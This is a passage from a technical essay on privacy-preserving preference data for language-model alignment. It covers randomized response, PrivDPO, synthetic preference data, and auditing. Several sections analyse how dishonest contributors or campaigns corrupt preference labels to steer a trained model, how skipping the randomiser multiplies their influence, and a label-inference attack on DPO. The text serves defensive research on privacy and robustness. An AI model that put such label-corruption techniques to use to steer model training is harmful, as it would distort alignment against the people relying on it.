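The formula is exact for a comparison that splits people evenly, and a good approximation for most contested ones. When nearly everyone agrees, it underestimates the effect of the noise, because the true labels hardly vary and almost all the uncertainty comes from the added noise. This matters less than it appears from the last column, since a collector rarely needs to know whether 94% or 96% of people prefer an answer.

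Lambert describes a half-million-dollar labelling contract as small. At the same price per label, collecting the same information at an epsilon of 1 would cost about $2.3 million.

### What the theory guarantees

Proofs about preference training arrive at the same price. Chowdhury and colleagues studied a reward model that scores an answer by adding up $d$ weighted features. With $n$ labels, they found that local DP adds an error to the weights that grows in proportion to

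$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Wu and colleagues, whose analysis of randomised labels is the source of the rule about their worth, went on to the language model itself. They measured how far it falls short of the best possible model on the usual training objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Apart from factors that don't depend on privacy, the shortfall is at most about

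$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}\cdot\frac{\log N}{n},$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of different reward functions that the collector considers. They also proved that no method limited to locally randomised labels can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, so a cleverer algorithm won't remove the cost.

If researchers judge the model by reward alone, without the penalty, the bound on its shortfall in the best earlier results shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. At an epsilon of 1, a collector that can buy 4.7 times as many labels gets the same bound as it would without the privacy noise. With no extra labels, it can expect the bound to be 4.7 times as large with the penalty and 2.2 times as large without it.

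Central DP is much cheaper here too. For their private reward model, Cho and Sun derive a shortfall of order

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the error added by privacy protection. With 32,000 records and an epsilon of 0.5, the second is 8,000 times smaller than the first. The formula leaves out constants that could narrow this gap considerably, but privacy's share of the error still shrinks as the dataset grows. Under local DP, that share stays the same because the multiplier is the same for a thousand labels as for a million.

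### Added noise and ordinary disagreement

Preference labels are noisy even without privacy protection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, each labeller would depart from the majority view about 16% of the time. Randomized response reverses labels at that rate when epsilon is about 1.65. At an epsilon of 1, it reverses 27% of labels, and two labellers' recorded choices would agree only 55% of the time.

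The software keeps each label with probability $\sigma(\varepsilon)$, where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function that the Bradley-Terry model applies to the gap between two scores. At an epsilon of 1, it therefore reverses labels as often as people would, under that model, pick the weaker answer when the better one scores one point higher.

People disagree more on some comparisons than on others, so a collector can learn from this noise which subjects are contested. Noise from randomly reversed labels carries no information, but the collector can correct for it.

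### Why reversed labels mislead DPO

A collector could ignore the reversals and run ordinary DPO on the recorded labels. Let $z$ be the margin by which the model favours the recorded winner, which is $\beta\,[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)]$ in the earlier notation. The loss for one label is then $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. If the recorded winner is the wrong one, the margin changes sign, and a little algebra gives

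$$\ell(-z) = \log(1+e^{z}) = \ell(z) + z.$$

Now let $t$ be the margin in favour of the answer that the contributor really preferred. The collector records that answer with probability $p$ and the other one otherwise, so the average loss is

$$p\,\ell(t) + (1-p)\,\ell(-t) = \ell(t) + (1-p)\,t.$$

Reversed labels add a penalty that grows with the margin. Even if everybody prefers the same answer, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the model learns to assign a probability of at most 73% to any answer being preferred, and more data won't raise that limit.

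The noise shrinks the model's margin on each comparison but keeps its sign, so in principle the model still learns which answer wins. But the margins shrink unevenly, by roughly half on contested pairs and by much more on one-sided pairs. This is a problem because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) removes this bias. Its authors were thinking of labels that are wrong by accident, but the correction works just as well for labels that software reverses on purpose. It subtracts a share of the loss that the opposite label would have produced:

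$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}(z) = \frac{p\,\ell(z) - (1-p)\,\ell(-z)}{2p-1} = \ell(z) - \frac{z}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The second form follows from $\ell(-z) = \ell(z)+z$ and the definition of $p$. To check the correction, write $c$ for $1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ and average over the two possible records:

$$p\,[\ell(t) - ct] + (1-p)\,[\ell(-t) + ct] = \ell(t) + (1-p)\,t - (2p-1)\,ct = \ell(t).$$

The last step holds because $(2p-1)\,c$ equals $1-p$. On average, then, the collector trains on the loss it would have had with true labels.

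### PrivDPO as a corrected label

Jiang and colleagues reached the same result by a different method. They noticed that reversing a label changes only one number in DPO's update to the model. The direction of the update, apart from its sign, depends only on the prompt and the two answers, which they treat as public. The number that changes is the strength of the push towards the preferred answer, $\psi = \sigma(-t)$. If the contributor had preferred the other answer, the push along the same direction would be $\psi - 1$.

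Hiding the label therefore only requires randomising that number. Their method, PrivDPO, replaces $\psi$ with

- $\psi + c$, with probability $p$
- $\psi - 1 - c$, with probability $1-p$.

The program multiplies each example's loss by a random weight, either $1 + c/\psi$ or $1 - (1+c)/\psi$, which takes only a few extra lines of code. DP-SGD, by contrast, has to handle each example's gradient separately, and one gradient for a model with 32 billion parameters takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

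Jiang and colleagues present this as an alternative to randomized response. They write that removing the bias takes more than processing the reversed labels afterwards, and they do not discuss the 2024 correction. But the two methods turn out to be the same, as three steps show:

1. With the corrected loss, training pushes the model towards the recorded winner with strength $\sigma(-z) + c$. This is the derivative of $\ell_{\text{corrected}}$ with its sign changed.
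2. If the software kept the true label, $z = t$ and the push is $\psi + c$. This happens with probability $p$.
3. If the software reversed the label, $z = -t$. The push has strength $\sigma(t) + c = 1 - \psi + c$ but favours the wrong answer, so along the true direction it is $\psi - 1 - c$. This happens with probability $1-p$.

These are PrivDPO's two values with PrivDPO's two probabilities. For a single pass through the data, the two procedures produce updates with identical distributions.

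Suppose epsilon is 1 and the model already leans the right way on some pair, so that a true label would push it with a strength of only 0.2:

| Training method | Push if the label is kept (73%) | Push if the label is reversed (27%) | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| Reversed labels, uncorrected | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.07 |
| Corrected loss or PrivDPO | 0.78 | −1.38 | 0.20 |

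Without the correction, the average training update undoes some of what the model has learned about this pair. The correction makes the average update right, but the variance of single updates becomes 4.7 times as large as with uncorrected labels, so training needs more labels.

The equivalence matters because it means the collector doesn't need the true label. In PrivDPO as published, the collector stores that label and draws the random weight during training, so the worker who compares answers about unions would have to trust the collector with her real choice. With the corrected loss, her phone can reverse the label before sending it, and the collector gets the same training signal.

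Reusing the randomised labels also adds no privacy loss. A label that the rater's phone randomised once keeps its epsilon of 1 however many training passes, models or settings the collector tries. PrivDPO, by contrast, draws new weights on every pass, so three passes at an epsilon of 1 add up to an epsilon of 3.

Repeated passes over the same noisy labels don't average out the errors, because the same labels are reversed each time. The corrected loss also keeps falling without limit as the margin grows, whereas the ordinary loss levels off near zero. A large model that memorises individual pairs could therefore keep increasing its margin on false labels indefinitely. A collector that makes several passes would need to watch for this and stop training early.

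### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on three public datasets. Anthropic-HH contains human choices between chatbot answers, TL;DR contains human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback contains choices made by an AI judge. One of their measures, reward accuracy, is the share of unseen pairs on which training favoured the labelled winner. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model:

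| Dataset | No privacy | PrivDPO, epsilon 1 | Uncorrected, epsilon 1 | PrivDPO, epsilon 0.5 | Uncorrected, epsilon 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| TL;DR | 67.5% | 67.1% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.8% | 70.4% | 68.2% | 67.4% |

At an epsilon of 1, the privacy noise lowered scores by about one point or less on every dataset. That drop is surprisingly small given that the software reverses more than a quarter of the labels, and the size of the datasets probably explains much of it. Anthropic-HH has 161,000 comparisons, which at this epsilon are equivalent to about 34,000 true labels. A collector with 2,000 comparisons about sexual health would have the equivalent of 430.

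PrivDPO's advantage in accuracy over uncorrected labels is less certain. Most results come from a single run, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so the gaps on TL;DR and UltraFeedback at an epsilon of 1 could be chance. All methods used the same learning rate and a single training pass, and nobody tested whether uncorrected labels would have caught up with different settings. PrivDPO's lead was much clearer on the measure the researchers consider most important, the average margin by which the model favours the labelled winner. On Anthropic-HH at an epsilon of 1, this margin was 0.32 with PrivDPO, 0.11 with uncorrected labels and 0.39 without privacy. But uncorrected label reversals shrink the margin even where the model picks the right winner.

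The correction helped larger models more. On Anthropic-HH at an epsilon of 0.5, PrivDPO's accuracy rose from 59.4% with 3 billion parameters to 65.6% with 14 billion, and was 65.2% with 32 billion. Without the correction, accuracy stayed at about 59% up to 14 billion parameters and fell to 55.5% with 32 billion.

Accuracy on pairs doesn't show how well a model writes, so the researchers also had GPT-4.1 compare the models' answers. At an epsilon of 0.5, models trained with PrivDPO won between 40% and 50% of comparisons with models trained without privacy, depending on the model and dataset. With Qwen on Anthropic-HH they won 49%, although their reward accuracy was five points lower. The two measures evidently capture different things, so a collector should check both.

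The experiments also include an attack that the earlier membership tests left out. The attacker knows the prompt and both answers, and uses the model to guess which one the contributor preferred. With ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH, the attacker's accuracy on the training labels was 9.8 percentage points higher than the model's performance on unseen pairs would explain. With PrivDPO at an epsilon of 1, the excess was 0.6 points. The attack is simple, and the formal guarantee covers much stronger ones, but the result confirms that DPO memorises choices and that noise largely prevents this.

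Before DPO, developers usually train a model to imitate the winning answers, which would reveal the labels before the private method started. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by training the model to imitate both answers equally. If the labels were randomised on the phone, a collector could safely use the recorded winners instead.

DP-SGD did much worse, although it protected the whole record and not just the label. At an epsilon of 16, which offers almost no formal protection, it reached only 55% on Anthropic-HH and took six times as long as ordinary training.

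### Letting the model fill in the labels

When epsilon is very small, a partly trained model may know better than a randomised label which answer people prefer. Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, built a method on this idea. In its two-stage form, it works as follows:

1. It splits the comparisons into two halves and randomises all the labels once.
2. It trains a first model on the randomised labels of the first half.
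3. That model predicts a winner for each comparison in the second half.
4. The method combines each prediction with the randomised label by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the winner that makes both most probable.
5. It trains the final model on the resulting labels.

At an epsilon of 0.1, models trained this way won, in the best cases, 2.5 times as often as models trained on plain randomised labels and three times as often as those trained with DP-SGD. The models were versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with at most about a billion parameters. Small epsilons are useful because a worker who gives 20 labels at 0.1 each has a total epsilon of only 2.

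If the model and the randomiser each have a fixed error rate, the combining step always picks the winner given by the more reliable of the two. At an epsilon of 0.1 the randomised label is right 52.5% of the time, so the prediction of a model that is right 55% of the time replaces it whenever they differ. Applied strictly, the rule then makes no use of the labels from contributors in the second half. This raises average accuracy on subjects where people mostly agree, but a collector that asks about unions or abortion wants to hear from people whose answers it can't predict.

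### Protecting the reward model instead

Protecting whole records may still be possible, even though DP-SGD performs poorly with DPO. Cho and Sun argue that DP-SGD works better on a reward model. DPO's gradients have no upper limit on their size, because they depend on the probabilities of long texts, so clipping them to a fixed maximum distorts many. A reward model that only learns weights for fixed features has gradients of limited size, so the trainer can choose a clipping threshold that distorts very few.

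One published study trained a single layer of weights on top of a frozen Gemma-2B, a small open model, using 32,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The resulting model picked the labelled winner of unseen pairs 58.9% of the time at an epsilon of 0.5, 59.4% at 1 and 59.7% at 2. Accuracy barely rose as the noise fell, which suggests that the frozen features limited it more than privacy did. But the study includes no version trained without privacy, so the accuracy lost to privacy remains unknown.

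The two other methods, which train the language model itself with DP-SGD, scored 52% to 53%. This comparison somewhat favours the reward model, because Cho and Sun scored the other methods by which answer had the higher total probability under the language model. That measure penalises long answers, since each additional word lowers the probability.

Simulations with a known reward give cleaner evidence. With 1,000 comparisons, an epsilon of 1 and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, the private reward model missed 43% of the possible improvement, while private DPO did far worse than the starting model. The reward model's advantage over DPO disappeared under a weaker penalty, and private DPO did better with only 100 comparisons and the weakest penalty.

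A collector can use the private reward model without further training by having an ordinary language model write several answers and picking the one the reward model scores highest. In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. With two or four answers to pick from, the chosen one contained an invented number, and with eight or more it was a refusal. This method only selects among answers the language model already produces, so it can't teach that model anything new.

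### Replacing the data altogether

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace the private comparisons with artificial ones. Their method, DPPrefSyn, turns each answer in a private comparison into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then represents the comparison by the difference between the two lists. It sorts the comparisons into five groups that each reflect similar tastes and trains a small reward model for each group, adding noise throughout. Another language model then writes five answers to each of many public prompts. For every prompt, the method picks one group at random, giving larger groups a higher chance, and records the answers that group's reward model scores highest and lowest as a new comparison. The collector can train any number of models on the artificial data without weakening the privacy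 guarantee.

GPT-4o judged how often the trained models' answers beat the preferred answers in the test data:

| Dataset | Artificial data, epsilon 2 | Artificial data, no privacy | Real data, epsilon 2 | Real data, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 56.5% | 57.5% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| TL;DR | 68.5% | 72.2% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| OpenAssistant | 11.0% | 12.4% | 6.2% | 8.2% |

Privacy lowers the score by one to four points, which is the difference between the first two columns. The advantage of the first column over the last comes mostly from the quality of the artificial answers, so it does not show that private data are better than real data. On Anthropic-HH, a model that had only imitated the preferred artificial answers already scored 55.2%, and learning from the comparisons added little more than one point, compared with six on TL;DR.

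Whether DPPrefSyn beats private training on the real data can depend on which model writes the answers. When Gao and Yang trained Llama-3-8B on the OpenAssistant task at an epsilon of 4, it scored 60% with answers from one model and 42% with answers from another, while private training on the real data scored 46%. They also report that DPPrefSyn stayed ahead in separate tests where all methods used the same prompts or the same answer-writing model. The method has another drawback for sensitive subjects, because it applies people's preferences to public prompts, which may not include the questions a patient would ask.

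### Survey answers with several options

In the World Values Survey experiments by Qi and colleagues, the best private model predicted a group's median answer with an average error of 8.9% of the scale, against 9.2% for the model without privacy. The private model used an epsilon of 16. At that setting, with four options, the chance that randomized response changed even one of the 1,500 training labels was about one in 2,000. The two models almost certainly trained on the same labels, so the difference between them reflects variation between training runs, and the comparison doesn't show how label noise affects accuracy.

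In a second, more informative test, Qi and colleagues trained a model on sampled answers from Global OpinionQA, a collection of people's opinions in many countries, and measured how closely the model's distribution of answers matched each country's. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Match with public opinion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.686 |
| Randomized response, epsilon 1 | 0.748 |
| Randomized response, epsilon 5 | 0.836 |
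| Randomized response, epsilon 10 | 0.846 |
| No privacy | 0.843 |

At an epsilon of 1, the model made only about 40% of the improvement it made without privacy. At an epsilon of 5, it made nearly all of the improvement, but an observer's odds can then change by a factor of up to 148. Privacy reduced the improvement more than in the PrivDPO experiments. One reason is that randomized response keeps the true answer less often when there are more options. With four options and an epsilon of 1, it keeps the true answer 48% of the time. Another reason is that the pipeline doesn't correct for the noise, which shifts every country's answers towards an even split. The collector knows the size of this shift and could reverse it in the model's predicted shares, using the same estimator it would use for a survey.

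### When honesty pays for the noise

All these researchers added noise to labels that people had given without protection, so they could measure how much the noise harms a trained model, but not whether protection makes the labels more honest. In their tests, greater honesty would even lower a model's score. If nervous workers hid their support for unions in both the training and test data, a model trained on their real preferences would disagree with the test labels.

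An example with invented numbers shows how much more honest workers must become to offset the noise. Suppose 60% of workers prefer answers that give the first steps towards forming a union, and a collector has 300 labels on such comparisons, each from a different worker. The model only has to learn which kind of answer most workers prefer. Without protection, some workers who prefer these answers hide it. With randomized response at an epsilon of 1, either all of these workers become honest or half of them still hide their preference.

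| Supporters who hide their preference without protection | Chance of learning the right preference: no protection | Epsilon 1, all honest | Epsilon 1, half still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 95% | 87% |
| 15% | 64% | 95% | 81% |
| 20% | 24% | 95% | 74% |

If protection makes everyone honest, its benefit outweighs the noise it adds once about 9% of the supporters would otherwise hide their preference. If it persuades only half of those who would hide it, the threshold is about 12%. These thresholds hardly depend on the number of labels, unlike in Warner's comparison of survey estimates, because more labels reduce the effect of chance variation under both methods. But above 17%, the unprotected labels favour the wrong answer, and collecting more of them only increases the model's confidence in that answer.

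The threshold depends on epsilon and on how divided people are. At an epsilon of 2, full honesty offsets the noise if 4% of supporters would otherwise hide their preference, and at an epsilon of 0.5 the figure is 13%. If 80% of workers preferred the first steps, the break-even point at an epsilon of 1 would rise to 20%, because the first steps would keep their majority even if many supporters hid. If protection changes nobody's behaviour, the noise only makes the model more likely to learn the wrong preference, as long as fewer than 17% of supporters hide in the original case. A collector with a large budget could make up for the noise by gathering 1,400 labels instead of 300.

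## Auditability: checking feedback that nobody may read

Buying more labels makes up for random noise, but it doesn't help against people who all cheat in the same direction. If one label in twenty comes from a campaign against unions, the campaign's share will be the same in a dataset ten times as large. The sixth premise is that the collector can still find such problems when it can't read people's real choices.

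### What an auditor wants to know

An audit of feedback can have four aims:

- to confirm that the contributors are real people and that each counts once
- to confirm that they read both answers with reasonable care
- to find out whether a group, a labelling firm or an insider is steering the model
- to confirm that the collector keeps its privacy promise.

Each aim needs its own evidence, because a contributor can meet one and fail another. A worker who clicks at random is a real person who isn't trying to steer the results, but the answers are careless. Fifty members of a campaign may all read carefully and still be trying to steer the results. Collectors will check for these problems out of self-interest, but someone else has to check the collectors' own conduct.

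A collector that can read the labels has some simple tools. It mixes in test questions with known answers, compares annotators who judged the same pair, traces a bad label to its source, and deletes a person's labels on request. Privacy methods remove different parts of this toolkit:

| Method | Test questions | Agreement between annotators | Tracing a bad label | Deletion on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
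| Central DP | Work as usual | Works as usual | Works as usual | Works for stored labels |
| Randomized response, filed by worker number | Need about eight times as many | Works for large groups, rarely for one person | Leads to a worker, but not to what they chose | Works for stored labels |
| Shuffling | Can't be matched to a worker | Works for a comparison, not for a worker | Impossible if the shuffler keeps no list | Impossible after shuffling |
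| Secret sharing or secure aggregation | Need a special computation | Needs a special computation | Impossible from the totals | Possible only before the servers add up the shares |
| Trusted execution environment | Work if the program inside does the grading | Works if the program does the comparing | Depends on the program | Depends on the program |

Even where deletion works, it doesn't remove the label's influence from a model that has already trained on it.

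Suppose a careful worker gets 95% of test questions right and a careless one clicks at random. With true labels, the collector needs about eight questions to tell them apart with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. Under randomized response with an epsilon of 1, the careful worker's recorded score falls to 71%, and the collector needs nearly 60 questions.

Randomisation lowers agreement between annotators more, because it may reverse either label. Two annotators normally agree about 73% of the time, so a collector could spot the random clicker by comparing about 46 labels with a colleague's. When the recorded agreement falls to 55%, the collector needs about 1,100 labels. It can still measure how careful a thousand workers are on average, but it can seldom tell which ones to dismiss. A worker accused of sabotage can truthfully reply that the software reverses more than a quarter of everyone's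 labels.

### What one cheat can do

Randomized response also gives dishonest people extra influence. To correct for the noise, the collector counts each recorded "yes" as $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ people and each recorded "no" as $-1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ people, which are 1.58 and −0.58 at an epsilon of 1. A worker who follows the rules adds 1 to the estimate on average if they prefer the first steps towards a union, and 0 if they prefer the advice to talk to management. A worker who skips the randomization and sends "yes" adds 1.58.

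If that colleague lies about her preference but lets the software randomise her answer, she adds 1 instead of 0. If she bypasses the software and always reports "yes", she adds 1.58.

| Epsilon | Effect of one lie | Effect of always reporting "yes" | Shift if 50 of 1,000 workers always report "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 person | 1.02 people | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 1 person | 1.58 people | 7.9 points |
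| 0.5 | 1 person | 2.54 people | 12.7 points |
| 0.1 | 1 person | 10.5 people | 52.5 points |

The last column assumes that all 50 really prefer the other answer. Stronger privacy makes the problem worse, since the collector has to scale up each record more.

People can also gain influence this way without misstating their view. *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* (Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa) points out that a voter who wants a candidate to look popular has a reason to skip the coin and name the candidate. Suppose all 400 union supporters among the 1,000 workers do this while the other 600 follow the rules. Estimated support for the union rises from 40% to 63%.

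The same multiplier applies when a collector trains a model with DPO and the corrected loss. In the earlier pair, a true label pushes the model the right way with a strength of 0.2. A false label pushes with −0.8 on average if it goes through the randomiser, and with −1.38 if it bypasses it. Compared with the true label, the first changes the push by 1 and the second by 1.58.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness affects every local method in which each person sends a single message without further exchanges, whatever randomiser it uses. If $m$ of $n$ people cheat on a yes-or-no question, they can shift the estimate by about $m/(\varepsilon n)$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, whereas lying about their answers would shift it by at most $m/n$. Local DP makes each message almost independent of the sender's real answer, so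 the collector has to treat small differences between messages as signs of large differences between people. Cheats can therefore have a large effect on the estimate by producing only small differences.

Their exact factor is $(e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, or 2.16 at an epsilon of 1. It is larger than 1.58 because they start from an evenly divided population. Half of the cheats would have said "yes" anyway, so lying gains nothing from them, but skipping the randomiser still gains 0.58 from each.

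With $d$ possible answers, the cheats can distort the whole distribution by roughly $m\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n)$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The choice of method matters a great deal, even between methods that are equally accurate when everyone is honest. Suppose workers rank four answers, which gives 24 possible orders, and the collector wants to count how many rank answer A above answer B. At an epsilon of 1, one cheat can add about 8 people to that count if the software randomises the order as a single choice among 24. One cheat can add about 30 if the software instead randomises 24 separate yes-or-no entries, which is the more accurate method for honest rankings. Asking only about A and B reduces this to 1.58.

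Cheu, Smith and Ullman recommend either enforcing honest randomisation or using cryptography that needs less noise per person. Shuffling reduces the noise each person needs to add. With 10,000 workers and an overall epsilon of 1, each phone can use a local epsilon of about 4.1, and a worker who always reports "yes" then counts as only 1.02 people.

### Lies before the noise and tampering after it

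Theorists have worked out how much false labels harm a trained model when the labels are also randomised for privacy. The harm depends on whether the labels are corrupted before or after randomisation. A worker who enters a false label into software that works correctly corrupts the data before randomisation, while someone who bypasses the software or edits the randomised records on the collector's server corrupts it afterwards.

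*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares the two orders for both reward models and DPO. It assumes models built on a weighted sum of fixed features, and an attacker who can inspect the data before choosing which labels to change. The guarantee is worse by a factor of $c = (e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ when corruption comes after the noise, the same factor that Cheu, Smith and Ullman found for surveys.

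They also tested the difference on GPT-2 Large, a small and old language model. The data were 1,697 artificial comparisons between a cautious and a risky answer to a financial question, and they corrupted 10% of the labels. Another language model then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training. The shares of false labels below follow from their procedure:

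| Epsilon | Order | False labels in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corruption before the noise | 31.5% | 69.6% |
| 1 | Corruption after the noise | 34.2% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | Corruption before the noise | 40.2% | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | Corruption after the noise | 44.0% | 58.6% |

When corruption comes first, the randomiser turns some false labels back into true ones. The gap at an epsilon of 0.5 is more convincing than the gap at 1, which could be chance because results varied by about five points between the five runs.

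Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, extended the theory to models as flexible as neural networks. DPO's loss has no upper limit, so a single false label can have a very large effect on training. Their method instead uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which can't exceed a fixed size. They also analysed central DP, where contributors can corrupt labels only before the collector adds noise. In that setting, the harms from corruption and noise add together without magnifying each other.

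Weng and colleagues later proved that the same method does better than its inventors had shown. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels is corrupt, the trained model's reward falls short of the best by at most about

$$\kappa\left(c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}} + \alpha\right) \text{ (corruption first)}, \qquad \kappa\left(c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}} + c\,\alpha\right) \text{ (noise first)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels and $N$ is the number of candidate models. The factor $\kappa$ is larger when the training data contain few answers like those a good model would give. With 5% corrupt labels and an epsilon of 1, the corruption terms are 0.05 and 0.11, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 in the earlier proof. No method can improve on how the new terms depend on $\alpha$ and epsilon.

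Only the first term in each bound shrinks as the collector gathers more labels, so gathering more doesn't remove the effect of corruption. The collector can use the method without knowing how many labels are corrupt or whether the noise or the corruption came first. But the proof for fixed datasets assumes that the attacker chooses which labels to corrupt without regard to their values. For flexible models, nobody has yet proved a comparable bound against an attacker who reads the labels and changes the most useful ones.

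A collector's practical aim is to prevent tampering with the randomised labels, so that dishonest contributors can only lie in their original answers. Phones can sign each randomised label before sending it, so that later edits on the server can be detected, but this doesn't help if the contributor controls the signing program.

### Proving that the software flipped the coin

Cryptography can close this gap. The protocol by Ambainis and colleagues works much like a set of sealed envelopes. For an epsilon of about 1, it would run as follows:

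1. The worker's phone seals 100 envelopes in random order. It puts her real choice in 73 of them and the other choice in 27.
2. The phone proves that the envelopes contain a 73–27 split, without revealing which choice has the 73. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
3. The collector opens one envelope. The phone can't tell which one it opened, and the other 99 stay sealed.

The collector gets the worker's real choice with a probability of 73%, and the worker can't raise that probability. She also doesn't learn what the envelope contained, so she can't quit whenever the randomiser is about to report the answer she opposes. The protocol protects her because the collector can open only one envelope, and its contents remain deniable however much computing power anyone applies later. The paper also describes a more efficient version without protection against quitting, which a collector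 could use until suspiciously many workers quit.

*Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) adapts this idea to questions with many options. A set of 1,000 envelopes matched the intended probabilities noticeably better than a set of 100, but more envelopes require more computation and data transfer. The proofs reduce a cheat's influence from that of 1.58 people to that of one, but they can't stop someone from lying about her preference, as Kato and colleagues acknowledge.

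A newer design is fast enough for ordinary phones and also works with shuffling. In *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024), the phone and the server create the random numbers together, so neither controls them. The phone then proves it used them correctly. In tests on electricity and location data, this took less than two seconds on the contributor's side and 5 to 7 milliseconds on the server, and each value needed less than 500 bytes. At that speed, one server could check a million labels in about two hours.

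Their system also detects lies about the input, provided that a trusted component signs the original value. An electricity meter can sign its own readings, but no device can measure an opinion. A secure touchscreen could certify that somebody pressed the button for answer A, but not that she had read answer B or meant her choice. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) likewise relies on a value signed by a reputable authority, which suits facts such as a person's age better than opinions about unions.

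With secret sharing, the phone adds little or no noise of its own, so it needs only the simpler proof that the hidden vote is 0 or 1. This proof doesn't prevent one person from voting through several accounts.

### One person, one token

Anonymous credentials deal with multiple accounts. They let a contributor prove that she is entitled to take part without saying who she is. A common version uses blind signatures:

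1. The worker shows an issuer, such as a workers' association, that she is eligible.
2. Her phone creates a random serial number and disguises it. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the real one.
3. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the real serial number.
4. The worker sends the number and signature with her label. The collector checks the signature and rejects any number that it has seen before.

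The tokens require little computation. Even if the issuer and the collector compare their records, they can't use a token to work out who sent the label it came with, although an internet address or the time of sending might still identify the person.

The tokens are only as reliable as the issuer's checks. A careless issuer may give one person several tokens, a dishonest issuer can invent workers, and a real worker can sell her token. The issuer could publish the number of tokens it has signed, so outsiders can compare it with the size of the workforce. Fifty real people following a campaign's instructions would still pass every check, since each is entitled to one token.

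A collector that wants many labels from each person must give each worker either one token for all her comparisons or a new token for each. With one token, the collector can notice that a worker clicks at random, but it can also combine her answers to work out her views on sensitive topics such as unions. New tokens prevent the collector from doing either.

### Test questions outside the privacy guarantee

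The collector can check whether individuals work carefully by leaving some items unprotected. For example, it might ask which of two answers gives the right boiling point of water, and receive the choice without noise. Such choices reveal little about anyone. About eight of these questions would again be enough to catch someone who clicks at random, and the collector can drop a careless worker's labels before training.

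A worker who knows which questions will be used to check her work may read those carefully and rush through the rest. If the collector hides these checks among sensitive comparisons, she has to assume that any comparison might be unprotected, so the privacy promise no longer reassures her. A collector shouldn't solve this by secretly switching off the randomiser for a sensitive question, such as one about unions.

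A better solution is to grade the rater's answers on her own device. The device could check them, including those to factual questions on sensitive subjects, against an encrypted key and send only "passed" or "failed". The collector would need proof that the device ran the right program, and the pass mark would have to be low enough that failing doesn't reveal an opinion. A test based on factual errors can't show whether she thought hard about a comparison that has no right answer. People may also take less care when they feel anonymous.

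### Checking the collector

A contributor also needs evidence that the software protects her. A sealed processor and a public log, both of which Google uses for its Recorder app, can provide some of that evidence. An outside auditor reads the published code, builds it and checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

This approach requires the collector to give up some secrecy and somebody competent to read each new version. It also proves only that the published program ran. If that program contains a mistake, every sealed processor will run it with the mistake. A worker who has never heard of the log depends on others to inspect it.

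An auditor can also measure epsilon directly. For randomized response, the auditor feeds 10,000 artificial "yes" labels into the software and counts how many come out unchanged. At an epsilon of 1, about 7,310 should be unchanged. A test of this size measures epsilon to within about 0.05, assuming the software treats "yes" and "no" alike. The auditor can check that assumption with a second batch of "no" labels.

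Software that reverses exactly 27% of labels doesn't protect them if the collector knows the random numbers, because the collector can then undo every reversal. Jiang and colleagues state explicitly that PrivDPO's guarantee also holds only while the random bits stay secret. An auditor therefore has to replay training on artificial data, because anyone who had a real run's random numbers and the resulting updates could work out the labels. Counting reversals also doesn't show how often the software runs. A test of single items would have missed the daily renewal of the allowance in Apple's system.

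When noise is added during training, the auditor has to test the finished model. One way is to insert 200 artificial comparisons into the training data, choose each winner by a coin toss, and later try to guess the winners from the model. If the true epsilon per label is 1, no attack can guess more than 73% correctly on average, or 146 of the 200. A score of 170 therefore almost certainly means the guarantee is broken, but a score of 110 is much less informative because a better attack might have succeeded. These audits can refute a privacy claim but can't prove one, and each repetition on a large model requires another expensive training run.

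### How much inspection is enough

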